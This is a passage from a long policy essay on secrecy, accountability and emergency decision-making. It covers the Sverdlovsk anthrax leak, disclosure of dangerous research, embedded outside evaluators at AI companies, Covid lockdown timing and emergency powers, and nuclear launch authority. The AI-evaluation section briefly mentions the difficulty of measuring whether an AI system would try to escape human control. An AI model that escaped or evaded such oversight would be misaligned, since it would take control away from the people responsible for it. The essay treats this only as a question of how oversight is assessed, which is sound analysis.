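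Local doctors began treating patients without knowing what had made them ill. A pathologist identified anthrax at an autopsy about eight days after the leak. Antibiotics work best early in the disease, so an immediate warning would probably have saved lives, and it need not have revealed how the military made the spores.

President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Matthew Meselson, the biochemist who had supported Harvard's P3 laboratory in Cambridge, led a team that interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory. Meselson had earlier found the story about contaminated meat plausible, so the deception had misled an expert as well as the public.

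Governments can also miss their own mistakes. According to *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, the United States realised in 2015 that it had sent out live anthrax instead of inactivated samples in 575 shipments to eight countries over a decade. A commercial laboratory that had received a sample noticed the problem. Its staff were outside the military but, unlike the families in Sverdlovsk, they had the material.

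### How to deliberate without disclosing everything

People can often debate how much risk to accept without seeing the dangerous technical details. During the funding pause, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that each year of work on a dangerous, contagious flu virus in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier estimated that such a pandemic would happen less than once in billions of years. Both sides published their assumptions about accident rates and safety equipment without having to publish anything that would help an attacker. A citizens' assembly could have questioned them both and decided what level of risk the benefits justified.

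This approach fails when the size of the risk depends on the secret details. An assembly that met in January 2012 would have debated a virus that sounded far more frightening than the one in Fouchier's revised paper. Its members might have had good reasons for their values and still made the wrong decision about the experiment. Whoever prepares the public summary also has a lot of influence, because readers can't tell which inconvenient facts are missing.

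A government could instead show the full evidence to a few people who act for everyone else, such as legislators or citizens with security clearance. In 2003 the Bush administration briefed a handful of members of Congress about a secret surveillance programme. Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that, without being able to consult staff or a lawyer, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" it. Rockefeller kept a sealed copy of the letter and released it only after *The New York Times* revealed the programme in 2005. The administration could say it had informed Congress, although the members it briefed could do very little.

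Cleared panels therefore need their own technical advisers and some power beyond the right to listen, such as the power to delay a project. Larger panels bring in more points of view but make a leak more likely because, as in the unilateralist's curse, it takes only one member acting alone. A community member who signs a non-disclosure agreement to join a research institution's review group can vote against a proposal but can't tell the neighbours why.

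Secrecy with an end date avoids some of these problems. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly tell its maker privately and publish the details after a fixed period, which at Google's Project Zero is normally 90 days. This gives the maker time to fix the flaw and a reason to do so quickly, and the public eventually learns whether the maker fixed it.

Disclosing software flaws after a fixed delay works because a repair makes the information less dangerous, but the human immune system can't be updated in the same way. A recipe for a pandemic virus might be just as harmful after 90 days, so it can make more sense to withhold it until a condition is met than until a set date. In 2013 scientists announced what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence until a treatment was available. By 2015 other researchers had shown that an existing antitoxin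 neutralised it, so the condition for publication had already been met when the sequence was withheld. Wider access to the sequence might have revealed this sooner, but would have created a serious risk if the first team had been right.

Publishing the record of a decision years later can improve future decisions, though it can't change the original one. Officials may also take more care if they expect historians and voters to read their reasons. This can fail, as it did after the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, when the KGB seized records that investigators would have needed. Delayed publication is also of little help after an irreversible catastrophe.

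### Secrecy that the public has authorised

Voters can't hold a government responsible for what they don't know about, yet some policies they would support work only if parts of them stay hidden. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the Harvard political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that secrecy about a policy is justified only if the decision to keep it secret is itself public and open to debate. Voters can decide whether police may use unmarked cars, for example, without learning where the cars are.

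By this standard, the government could justify withholding the details of a dangerous virus if it first published a rule saying what kinds of detail it would withhold, who would decide and how anyone could appeal. Its secrecy about who sat on the 2017 review committee is much harder to defend. Naming the reviewers might have exposed them to harassment, but it would not have helped an attacker make or use a virus. The Soviet cover-up fails the standard completely because citizens did not know there was a secret.

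A weakness of Thompson's test is that people may approve a category that sounds reasonable, such as "national security", and never find out how widely officials apply it. A public rule therefore needs some reporting on its use, such as data on how often officials withheld information and whether an independent reviewer agreed. The annual reports under the 2026 research policy could do this if they include an explanation of what is missing as well as a list of the projects.

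### What outside evaluators can tell the public about AI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access to an AI company's systems. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators access to the evidence and lets them publish their conclusions. These evaluators resemble a panel with security clearance, except that they agree the terms with the company they are assessing.

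Anthropic announced in October 2026 that METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of frontier AI, would have this kind of access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms of their pilots.

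| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Six people for four months, with selected models and training records | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model design | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
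| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing learned from talking to staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What evaluators can say about the gaps | Whether they think a redaction is justified | How redactions limit their conclusions, and when OpenAI declines to confirm something | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions meaningfully affected their conclusions |

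OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that employees help evaluators find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

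The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction for capability thresholds. A company's most capable model may be unreleased, and its staff may already be using it to build the next one. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see them. The public will not learn what Transluce found about an internal model, even if that was its most important result.

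Most of the evidence has not been made public under Anthropic's terms, even though they look better as written. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators write that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, while its October announcement allowed redactions only in narrow categories. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

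METR still told the public something the company had not. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models it had in mid-July, and METR saw a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed, which was soon enough to inform a debate about the next model but too late for anyone outside to influence what Anthropic did with the models under review.

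Readers have to take much of this on trust. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that trust is a poor basis for safety standards at this stage, because there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accountants agree on how to interpret the figures. When experts disagree about the evidence, a private check gives readers one group's interpretation that other researchers can't test.

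However, giving more organisations access creates security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, which is a good reason to limit how much it stores but a weaker reason to limit what it may say.

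Biological details from a model's tests might stay dangerous for decades, so a company has a strong case for withholding them indefinitely. But a training method that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in a year or two, because the field moves so quickly. Companies could therefore agree to wait a fixed period and then release material they redacted for commercial reasons, as security researchers do with software flaws.

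The companies have published the general terms of their secrecy, which is part of what Dennis Thompson asks for. But they negotiated those terms privately with the evaluators, and voters had no say in them. California's SB 53 comes closer to public authorisation. The law requires developers to publish safety documents, but lets them redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Developers still make the first judgement about what to hide, but elected legislators chose the permitted reasons, and voters can press them to change the list.

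## Emergency powers in a pandemic

The bird-flu board could spend half a year on two papers because the experiments had stopped, but an epidemic keeps spreading while officials talk. An emergency power is authority to act quickly without the usual consent or procedure, normally for a limited time. In the first wave of Covid-19, 99 governments declared a state of emergency. Their record is a hard test for public participation because few dangers grow faster than an epidemic.

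### What a week's delay does

If infections double every three days, they grow about fivefold in a week (2^(7/3)). Britain's early epidemic may have grown slightly faster. *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0* (Dropkin, 2020) used deaths in England and Wales to estimate a growth rate equivalent to doubling every 2.7 days, or almost sixfold growth in a week.

| Infections double every | Growth in one day | Growth in a week | Growth in three weeks |
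|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.3 times | 5 times | 128 times |
| 7 days | 1.1 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 14 days | 1.05 times | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |

These figures assume that nobody changes their behaviour. In practice, people who hear about full hospitals start staying at home without an order, so the fastest growth doesn't last. The table still shows why no single answer about consultation fits a whole pandemic. A three-week public consultation, which is quick, would be disastrous at the first growth rate and possibly tolerable at the third.

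### The missing week in March 2020

The British government advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March 2020 and announced a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. By then Italy, Ireland, Poland, Spain and Austria had imposed lockdowns, according to *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*. New Zealand locked down before its first death, as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, points out, while England locked down 18 days after its first.

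Baroness Hallett, the former judge who chairs Britain's public inquiry, called the response "too little, too late". According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, almost half of the deaths in the first wave. Hallett also concluded that milder restrictions, introduced sooner, might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary.

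The number comes from a model in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The model divided England into seven regions, grouped residents by age, and treated care homes separately. The researchers fitted it to records of deaths, hospital patients, virus tests and blood samples, then reran it with different lockdown dates.

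| First lockdown | Estimated deaths to 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Delaying the lockdown by another week would have added about 84,000 deaths, more than three times as many as starting it earlier would have prevented. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought forward its autumn restrictions.

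Britain's statistics regulator objected to how the Inquiry had presented the result. Its director general, Humpherson (2026), wrote in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that a model can't have "established" how many people would have lived. He had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the 23,000 figure came from moving both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, though the Inquiry had described it as the effect of moving the lockdown alone. In a reply with the same title, Connah (2026), the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too strong but stood by the conclusion about timing, which rested on all the evidence, not one model. The correction makes the figure more useful for judging delay, because it now estimates the effect of taking both steps a week sooner.

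Other critics doubt the model itself. It allowed the trend in transmission to change only on 12 chosen dates, mostly those of government decisions. *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (Wood and Wit, 2021) rebuilt the 2020 version, let transmission vary smoothly and corrected two assumptions about how quickly the disease progresses. Infections then appeared to be falling some days before the lockdown began. The paper found "no sound basis" for using the model to say how many people would have died if the lockdown had begun on a different date. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2021) had reached a similar conclusion about the timing from death records.

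Wood and Wit conclude that the milder measures may have done more than Knock and colleagues thought, but not that lockdown had no effect. If so, lockdown had less effect than Knock and colleagues estimated, but starting the milder measures a week earlier would still have meant far fewer infections. An article in UnHerd (2025) goes further and accuses the Inquiry of ignoring published research on whether lockdowns reduced mortality at all. Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret because governments tended to lock down when their outbreaks were already severe. The exact figure of 23,000 is therefore doubtful, but it would be surprising if a week had made no difference while infections were doubling every few days.

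### Who was slow

Public deliberation did not cause the lost week, because ministers opened no consultation on the lockdown and the House of Commons did not vote on its rules until 4 May, six weeks after the announcement.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* lists other causes. Britain did too little testing to see how far the virus had spread. The health department gave misleading assurances, and officials widely believed the country was well prepared. Scientific advisers worked extremely fast, but ministers had not told them clearly what the policy was meant to achieve. The prime minister's circle often bypassed the Cabinet.

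Politicians also deferred to their experts. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, and Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, later told MPs that they had been reluctant to challenge the scientific consensus, according to Medical Xpress (2021). Hancock said that as early as 28 January he had found it difficult to press for widespread testing of people without symptoms, because of what his advisers told him. Adding voters can't correct a shared error like this one.

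On 9 March Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, warned that people would tire of restrictions if they began too early. Officials had little evidence for this, and people's behaviour suggested otherwise, since many were already travelling less before the law required it. The day after the lockdown announcement, 93% of Britons told the polling firm YouGov that they supported it. Some of that support was probably a reaction to the prime minister's broadcast, and a poll a week earlier might have shown less. But a quick survey takes a day or two and would have been a better guide than the officials' untested assumption.

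In autumn 2020 infections grew more slowly, and the four governments of the United Kingdom faced much the same choice but made it in different ways.

| Government | Who decided | What it did in autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, for England | The prime minister's circle, with the Cabinet often sidelined | Scientists suggested a short lockdown on 21 September; a national one began on 5 November |
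| Scotland | A small group of ministers | Introduced strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown |
| Wales | The whole Cabinet, mostly by consensus | Received advice to tighten restrictions on 5 October; began a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October |
| Northern Ireland | An executive shared between rival parties | Held chaotic, divided meetings; began a four-week closure on 16 October, although advisers wanted six |

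The quickest and slowest governments both left the decision to a few people. Fortune (2020) reported that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, took weeks to choose between competing advice. By the time he announced a system of local restrictions, English hospitals had more Covid patients than on the day of the first lockdown. Northern Ireland, however, gives some support to the view that responses are slower and weaker when more people have a veto. Four cases can't settle the question, and they compare larger and smaller groups of politicians, since none of the four governments asked the public.

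### Whether concentrated power saved lives

Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, economists who study emergency law, have compared many more countries. In *Emergencies* (2022), they studied natural disasters and found that the more power a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, the more people die in a disaster of a given severity. They had not expected this, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

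The finding is a correlation. A country with a weak civil service might write generous emergency powers to compensate, and would lose more lives in an earthquake regardless of those powers. Most earthquake deaths also happen before anyone can declare an emergency, whereas a government still has time to prevent most of an epidemic. The study also found that presidential democracies saved more lives than parliamentary ones, which favours a kind of concentrated power.

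The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world, recorded violations of democratic standards in 144 countries between March and December 2020, including limits on the media, discrimination and emergency measures with no end date. Autocracies committed the most, though democracies committed some. Countries with more violations did not systematically have fewer COVID-19 cases or deaths. This is weak evidence about cause, because a government may crack down when an outbreak is already out of control, and autocracies may hide deaths. But hidden deaths would make harsh governments look more successful than they were, so they can't explain why no advantage appeared.

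Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, found that many governments used the first wave as an excuse to restrict the media. Such restrictions have little to do with speed, and closing a newspaper removes one of the ways a government finds out that it is wrong.

Democratic institutions didn't guarantee lawful behaviour either. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) finds that unlawful states of emergency were substantially more common among democracies, and that better rule of law went with a higher risk. One likely reason is that a government can only break limits that exist. Looser emergency provisions also raised the risk, so granting governments generous powers in the constitution did not keep them within those powers.

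### China's fast lockdown and slow warning

China's government had the most concentrated power of any large country, and used it both to stop the virus and to silence people who had noticed it. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan who died of Covid-19 the following February, warned former classmates in a private chat about patients with an illness like SARS. On 3 January police made him sign a statement that he had spread false comments. Officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus passed between people, and three days later they sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million.

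Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had acted one week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had acted three weeks earlier. These estimates come from a model and have the same weaknesses as the British ones. Nor does anyone know whether officials would have acted at once if the police had left Li alone. In Taiwan, however, a health official read a copy of the Wuhan doctors' warnings on an internet forum in the early hours of 31 December, and inspections of passengers on flights from Wuhan began that day. Taiwan recorded seven Covid deaths in 2020. Its officials could act within hours because someone had been free to pass on unconfirmed warnings, but openness was only part of its success, since Taiwan is an island and had been preparing since SARS.

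China's lockdown worked, with very few deaths officially recorded in almost three years, while many democracies did far worse. The exit was a disaster because the government dropped most restrictions on 7 December 2022, after protests in late November, at the start of winter and when only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose. Officials counted about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks. In *JAMA Network Open* in 2023, researchers estimated about 1.9 million excess deaths over two months (range 0.7 to 4.4 million). They relied on obituaries at three universities and internet searches because China did not publish better data.

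That exit was foreseeable at least a year ahead, which left time to find out why older people were refusing vaccines and to plan a gradual reopening. China's leaders could close a city in a day, but they treated criticism of the policy as disloyalty, so they had little warning of how badly it was failing until people protested in the streets.

### Trust and compliance

Supporters of participation say that people follow rules they trust. In a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues found that countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections. If the relationship were causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by about 40%. Whether a country was a democracy made no clear difference.

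Trusting countries also differ from others in wealth, equality and much else, and the researchers could adjust for only some of this. Britain offers a narrower comparison. In May 2020, newspapers revealed that Cummings had travelled across England during the lockdown. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues, who were surveying more than 40,000 people at the time, found that confidence in the government fell in England but not in Scotland or Wales, which had their own governments. Given the timing, the scandal probably caused the drop. The drop also shows how much trust depends on leaders obeying their own rules, which consultation can't replace. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that trust helps but little evidence that participation produces it.

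### A nine-hour public meeting

The American review of the first Covid vaccine shows how fast an open process can be. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech applied for emergency authorisation on 20 November 2020. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its analysis of the trial on 8 December, and its vaccine advisory committee met by video for about nine hours on 10 December. Anyone could watch the meeting or send written comments, and the FDA set aside an hour for outside speakers.

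The trial had about 44,000 participants. Eight people who received the vaccine caught Covid-19, compared with 162 who received a placebo. Committee members asked about allergic reactions, about how to keep the trial going once a vaccine was available, and about 16- and 17-year-olds, of whom the trial had included very few. They voted 17–4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks for people aged 16 and over. The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day.

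Britain was faster.

| Step | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Formal request | Pfizer applied on 20 November | The government asked the regulator to assess the vaccine on 20 November |
| Outside advice | Public meeting on 10 December | An expert commission met in private |
| Authorisation | 11 December | 2 December |
| First vaccination outside trials | 14 December | 8 December |

More than 40,000 Americans died of Covid-19 in the three weeks between application and authorisation. Most would have died even without the wait, because the first shipment held only about 2.9 million doses and a dose takes almost two weeks to start working. About 5,000 nursing-home residents were dying each week that December. As a rough estimate, if starting vaccination three weeks earlier had prevented half of those deaths for three weeks, it would have saved about 7,500 lives.

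Public review accounts for only part of that. FDA staff needed most of the time to reanalyse the trial data, which they would have done without a public meeting. Authorisation came three days after the analysis was published, a delay that led to about 1,100 deaths on the same assumption. If the public meeting caused the whole nine-day difference from Britain, it led to about 3,200 deaths. Both figures are probably too high, because American nursing homes took weeks to vaccinate their residents once they had the doses.

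In return for the delay, the FDA hoped to gain public confidence. In September 2020, 62% of Americans told KFF, a health research organisation, that they feared political pressure would make the agency rush a vaccine. Suppose public scrutiny persuaded one in a hundred Americans over 65, about 540,000 people, to get vaccinated when they would otherwise have refused. If each had a 1% chance of dying of Covid-19 without the vaccine, vaccinating them would have saved roughly 5,000 lives, enough to justify the delay.

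Nobody has shown that the public meeting made Americans more willing to be vaccinated. In KFF's polls, the share who were willing rose from 63% in September to 71% in December, but by then Americans had also seen excellent trial results. In Britain, experts reviewed the vaccine in private, and more than nine in ten people over 70 accepted it. But British people trusted their health service more to begin with, so the same secrecy might have done more damage in the United States.

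The Americans also gained safety information by going second. On the first day of the British campaign, two health workers with a history of severe allergies had serious reactions. The committee discussed them two days later, and the FDA told vaccination sites to have treatment ready. A regulator can't count on this benefit, because it depends on another country acting first.

The FDA saved time by debating part of the question before any company had applied. In June it published the minimum effectiveness it would accept, 50%. On 22 October the same committee met in public to discuss how much safety data to demand. By December its members had to decide only whether one vaccine met a standard they had already debated. The public could see clearly how the decision was made but had very little power over it, because the committee was mainly doctors and scientists, with a single consumer representative.

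### Decisions that lasted for months

Governments had to act within days for border closures, bans on large gatherings and stay-at-home orders to do much good. The consequences lasted for months or years, so governments had time to consult about how long schools should stay shut, who should be vaccinated first and what would have to happen before restrictions ended.

In the British model, delaying a decision appears much less dangerous at the end of a lockdown than at the beginning. Knock and colleagues estimated that relaxing the first English lockdown two weeks later would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December, compared with 23,000 for starting it one week earlier. Infections were falling by the end of the lockdown, so the default of keeping it in place was also safer, though each extra week meant lost income, schooling and social contact.

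Yet none of the four UK governments had a plan for leaving lockdown when they entered it, and the Inquiry found that they had not considered seriously enough how closing schools would affect children. English schools shut to most pupils in March 2020, and most did not fully reopen until September. During those five months, ministers could have consulted parents, teachers and teenagers, who knew things about home learning that epidemiologists did not.

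A few organisations showed that it was possible to consult the public during the pandemic. In May 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and its partners brought 28 members of the public together online for three weeks to discuss contact-tracing apps and the way out of lockdown. In September the US National Academies published a draft plan for sharing out scarce vaccines and received more than 1,400 comments in four days. In January 2021 France chose 35 citizens by lot to advise on its vaccination campaign, but the campaign had already started.

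Mask rules are a smaller example of the same missed chance. The British government advised people to wear face coverings on 11 May 2020 and made them compulsory on public transport on 15 June, then in other places in July and August. Ministers used an urgent procedure that let the rules take effect before Parliament voted. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, ministers also used this procedure in September to impose a legal duty to self-isolate, which people had been discussing for months.

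### How expiry and renewal worked

Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in three sitting days. Most of it would expire after two years, ministers had to report on it every two months, and the Commons voted every six months on whether to keep it. These safeguards did not apply to the lockdown, which ministers imposed through regulations under a 1984 public health law with weaker safeguards.

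The UK government had also considered using the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which would have required Parliament's approval within seven days and fresh regulations every 30 days, and let Parliament amend them. Officials advised against it, partly because the pandemic was not sudden enough to meet the Act's test of urgency and partly because a dedicated bill would give Parliament a say beforehand. In their briefing, they also warned of "substantial and repeated Parliamentary scrutiny". Under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, urgent regulations lapsed only if Parliament failed to approve them within 28 sitting days, as a minister explained in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19 and the Use and Scrutiny of Emergency Powers* (2022). MPs could accept or reject those regulations but not change them.

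By March 2022 the government had laid 582 sets of Covid regulations for England before Parliament, 118 of them under the urgent procedure. In Scotland and Wales, ministers sometimes replaced rules before members had debated the old ones.

The six-monthly votes improved little. MPs renewed the Act every time, the first time after a 90-minute debate. They could not reject one power and keep the others, which a committee of MPs called "take it or leave it", according to New Law Journal's *MPs give verdict on Covid laws* (2022). Few wanted to vote down sick pay and the registration of retired nurses to remove a power of detention. The committee's chair, William Wragg, complained that Parliament had never had the substantive debate ministers promised when the Act passed, as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act*.

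Pressure from MPs led ministers to promise in September 2020 that they would hold a vote before new national restrictions where possible. Johnson announced the second English lockdown on 31 October, the Commons approved it by 516 to 38 on 4 November, and it began the next day, five days after the announcement. At March's growth rates, infections would have tripled in five days, so the same promise would have been dangerous then.

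Denmark's deadline worked better. Its parliament passed emergency powers in March 2020 that would expire on 1 March 2021. When the government proposed a permanent replacement that autumn, the draft drew months of street protests and criticism from professional bodies. Because ministers could not renew the old law as a package, they had to negotiate, and the final law dropped the most disputed powers and let a parliamentary committee block major restrictions. Hungary's parliament, by contrast, let the government rule by decree in March 2020 with no end date. It withdrew that authority in June, but in doing so made it easier to declare a future medical emergency.

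The British Inquiry recommends that urgent regulations normally expire within two months, and that governments hold a vote on them within 21 days if they can't hold one beforehand. The UK government agreed that expiry dates and reports can be useful but did not commit to either, preferring to choose the procedure case by case. It will also review the Civil Contingencies Act by March 2027. Unless that review changes the rules, ministers in the next pandemic will again decide how soon Parliament can stop their regulations.

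## Who decides on nuclear weapons, and how fast

An American president who hears that Russian missiles are on their way may have less than ten minutes to decide, alone, whether to fire back, whereas British ministers had days to decide on a lockdown in March 2020. A nuclear launch is therefore the hardest case for anyone who wants more public participation, but most other decisions about nuclear weapons take years.

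### A launch decision, minute by minute

A missile can reach the United States from the other side of the world in about 30 minutes, or from a submarine closer to its coast in 15, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The timeline below mostly follows one for the longer flight by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons.

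| Minutes after the attack begins | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Early-warning crews confirm that an attack is under way, computers predict the targets, and officers call the president |
| 10 to 17 | Advisers brief the president, who deliberates and may consult other people |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president tells the Pentagon's war room which option to carry out, and proves his or her identity with a code |
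| 18 to 20 | The war room sends the order, about half as long as a tweet, to submarines, land-based missile crews and bombers |
| 20 to 22 | The crews check that the order is genuine |
| About 30 | The incoming warheads land |

The president gets about seven of the 30 minutes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the system, put the limit at ten minutes (The Japan Times, 2017).

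The briefing takes place in an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers. The commander of the nuclear forces explains the options. The president doesn't need the agreement of any of these people or of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. Blair pointed out in *Loose Cannons* (2020) that the defence secretary has no formal part in authorising the order either. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but they would have only moments to decide whether it was illegal, and nobody can call the missiles back after launch.

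In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) object to descriptions of this process as a march towards launch. They point out that a president can ask for more information, reconsider the options or do nothing. A president considering using nuclear weapons first may also have hours or days to decide, because there is no incoming missile to respond to.

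### How the decision came to belong to one person

Presidential control began as a way to slow the military down. After bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, American forces planned to drop a third atomic bomb on 19 August. President Harry Truman told military leaders not to use another without his explicit approval, as Kos and Gibbons (2025) recount in *A Sobering Duty*. In 1948 the National Security Council adopted a policy paper that reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King’s Weapons* traces the president's sole authority mainly to this policy tradition, although officials often cite the constitutional role of commander-in-chief.

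The argument from speed came later, when Soviet missiles made a sudden attack possible. NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* explains that this threat shaped the procedures, which favour quick action by one person. As a result, the rule that let the president, a civilian, stop the generals now lets the president start a nuclear war without anyone's agreement.

Officials have sometimes improvised a check on the president. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary during Richard Nixon's last weeks as president in 1974, later said he had told commanders to consult him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House. He had no clear legal power to intervene, and the commanders might not have obeyed him.

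### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet attack because someone had mistakenly run a test scenario on the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alarm within minutes.

On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false warning of a missile attack. Bomber crews started their engines, but the number of missiles on the screens kept changing and differed between command posts, and the sensors again showed nothing.

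The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after it had shot down a South Korean airliner. A new satellite system showed one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. The false alarm was caused by sunlight on high clouds. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, but if he had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would have had very little time to find the mistake.

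In all three cases, people could check the warning against independent evidence. Suppose satellites and radars each give a false warning on one day in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day about once in a million days, or roughly every 2,700 years. But if both feed a single computer and officers see only its screen, one faulty chip can corrupt both warnings. Shared errors limit large groups of voters in the same way, and adding more people to the president's conference call would not solve the problem if they all heard the same mistaken briefing.

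Chambers and colleagues note that officials identified every false missile warning before a president had to make a decision, and that engineers have since added safeguards. This is reassuring, but there have been few serious alarms, and none while the two countries were at war. Chambers and colleagues think the greater danger is that leaders will misread a real conflict when they have little time to gather information.

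### Why the clock is so short

The president must decide before an incoming missile lands only if the United States wants to fire weapons that the attack would otherwise destroy. These are mostly its land-based missiles, which sit in fixed silos at known locations, whereas submarines at sea are very hard to find and bombers can take off. NTI says the fast system exists because of this option, called "launch under attack". Britain's own warheads are all on submarines, so it has no silo missiles that it would need to fire before an attack destroyed them.

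The United States says it does not rely on launching under attack, and it has enough weapons besides its silo missiles to retaliate afterwards. A president could therefore wait for the warheads to land, which would remove any doubt about whether the attack was real. Some strategists would go further and scrap the silo missiles, so that no president would feel pressure to use them.

Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping the option to launch the silo missiles before they are hit, because Russia might be more tempted to strike first in a severe crisis if it were confident of destroying them on the ground. They prefer to reduce the pressure to decide quickly by training advisers, improving warning systems and protecting communications. Abolishing the silo missiles would still leave some urgency, since an attack on Washington could kill the president or cut the lines to the forces.

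Several minutes of deliberation therefore depend on a choice about weapons that Congress and successive presidents have had decades to reconsider. The public could take part in that choice without being consulted during an attack.

### Nuclear decisions that take years

Governments also decide which weapons to build, whether to test them, whether to threaten first use and which treaties to sign. Public pressure has influenced some of these decisions.

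In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Protests grew over the next few years, and in 1961 about 50,000 American women demonstrated on a single day. Families around St Louis also gave researchers roughly 300,000 baby teeth, which helped show how much strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, children were absorbing.

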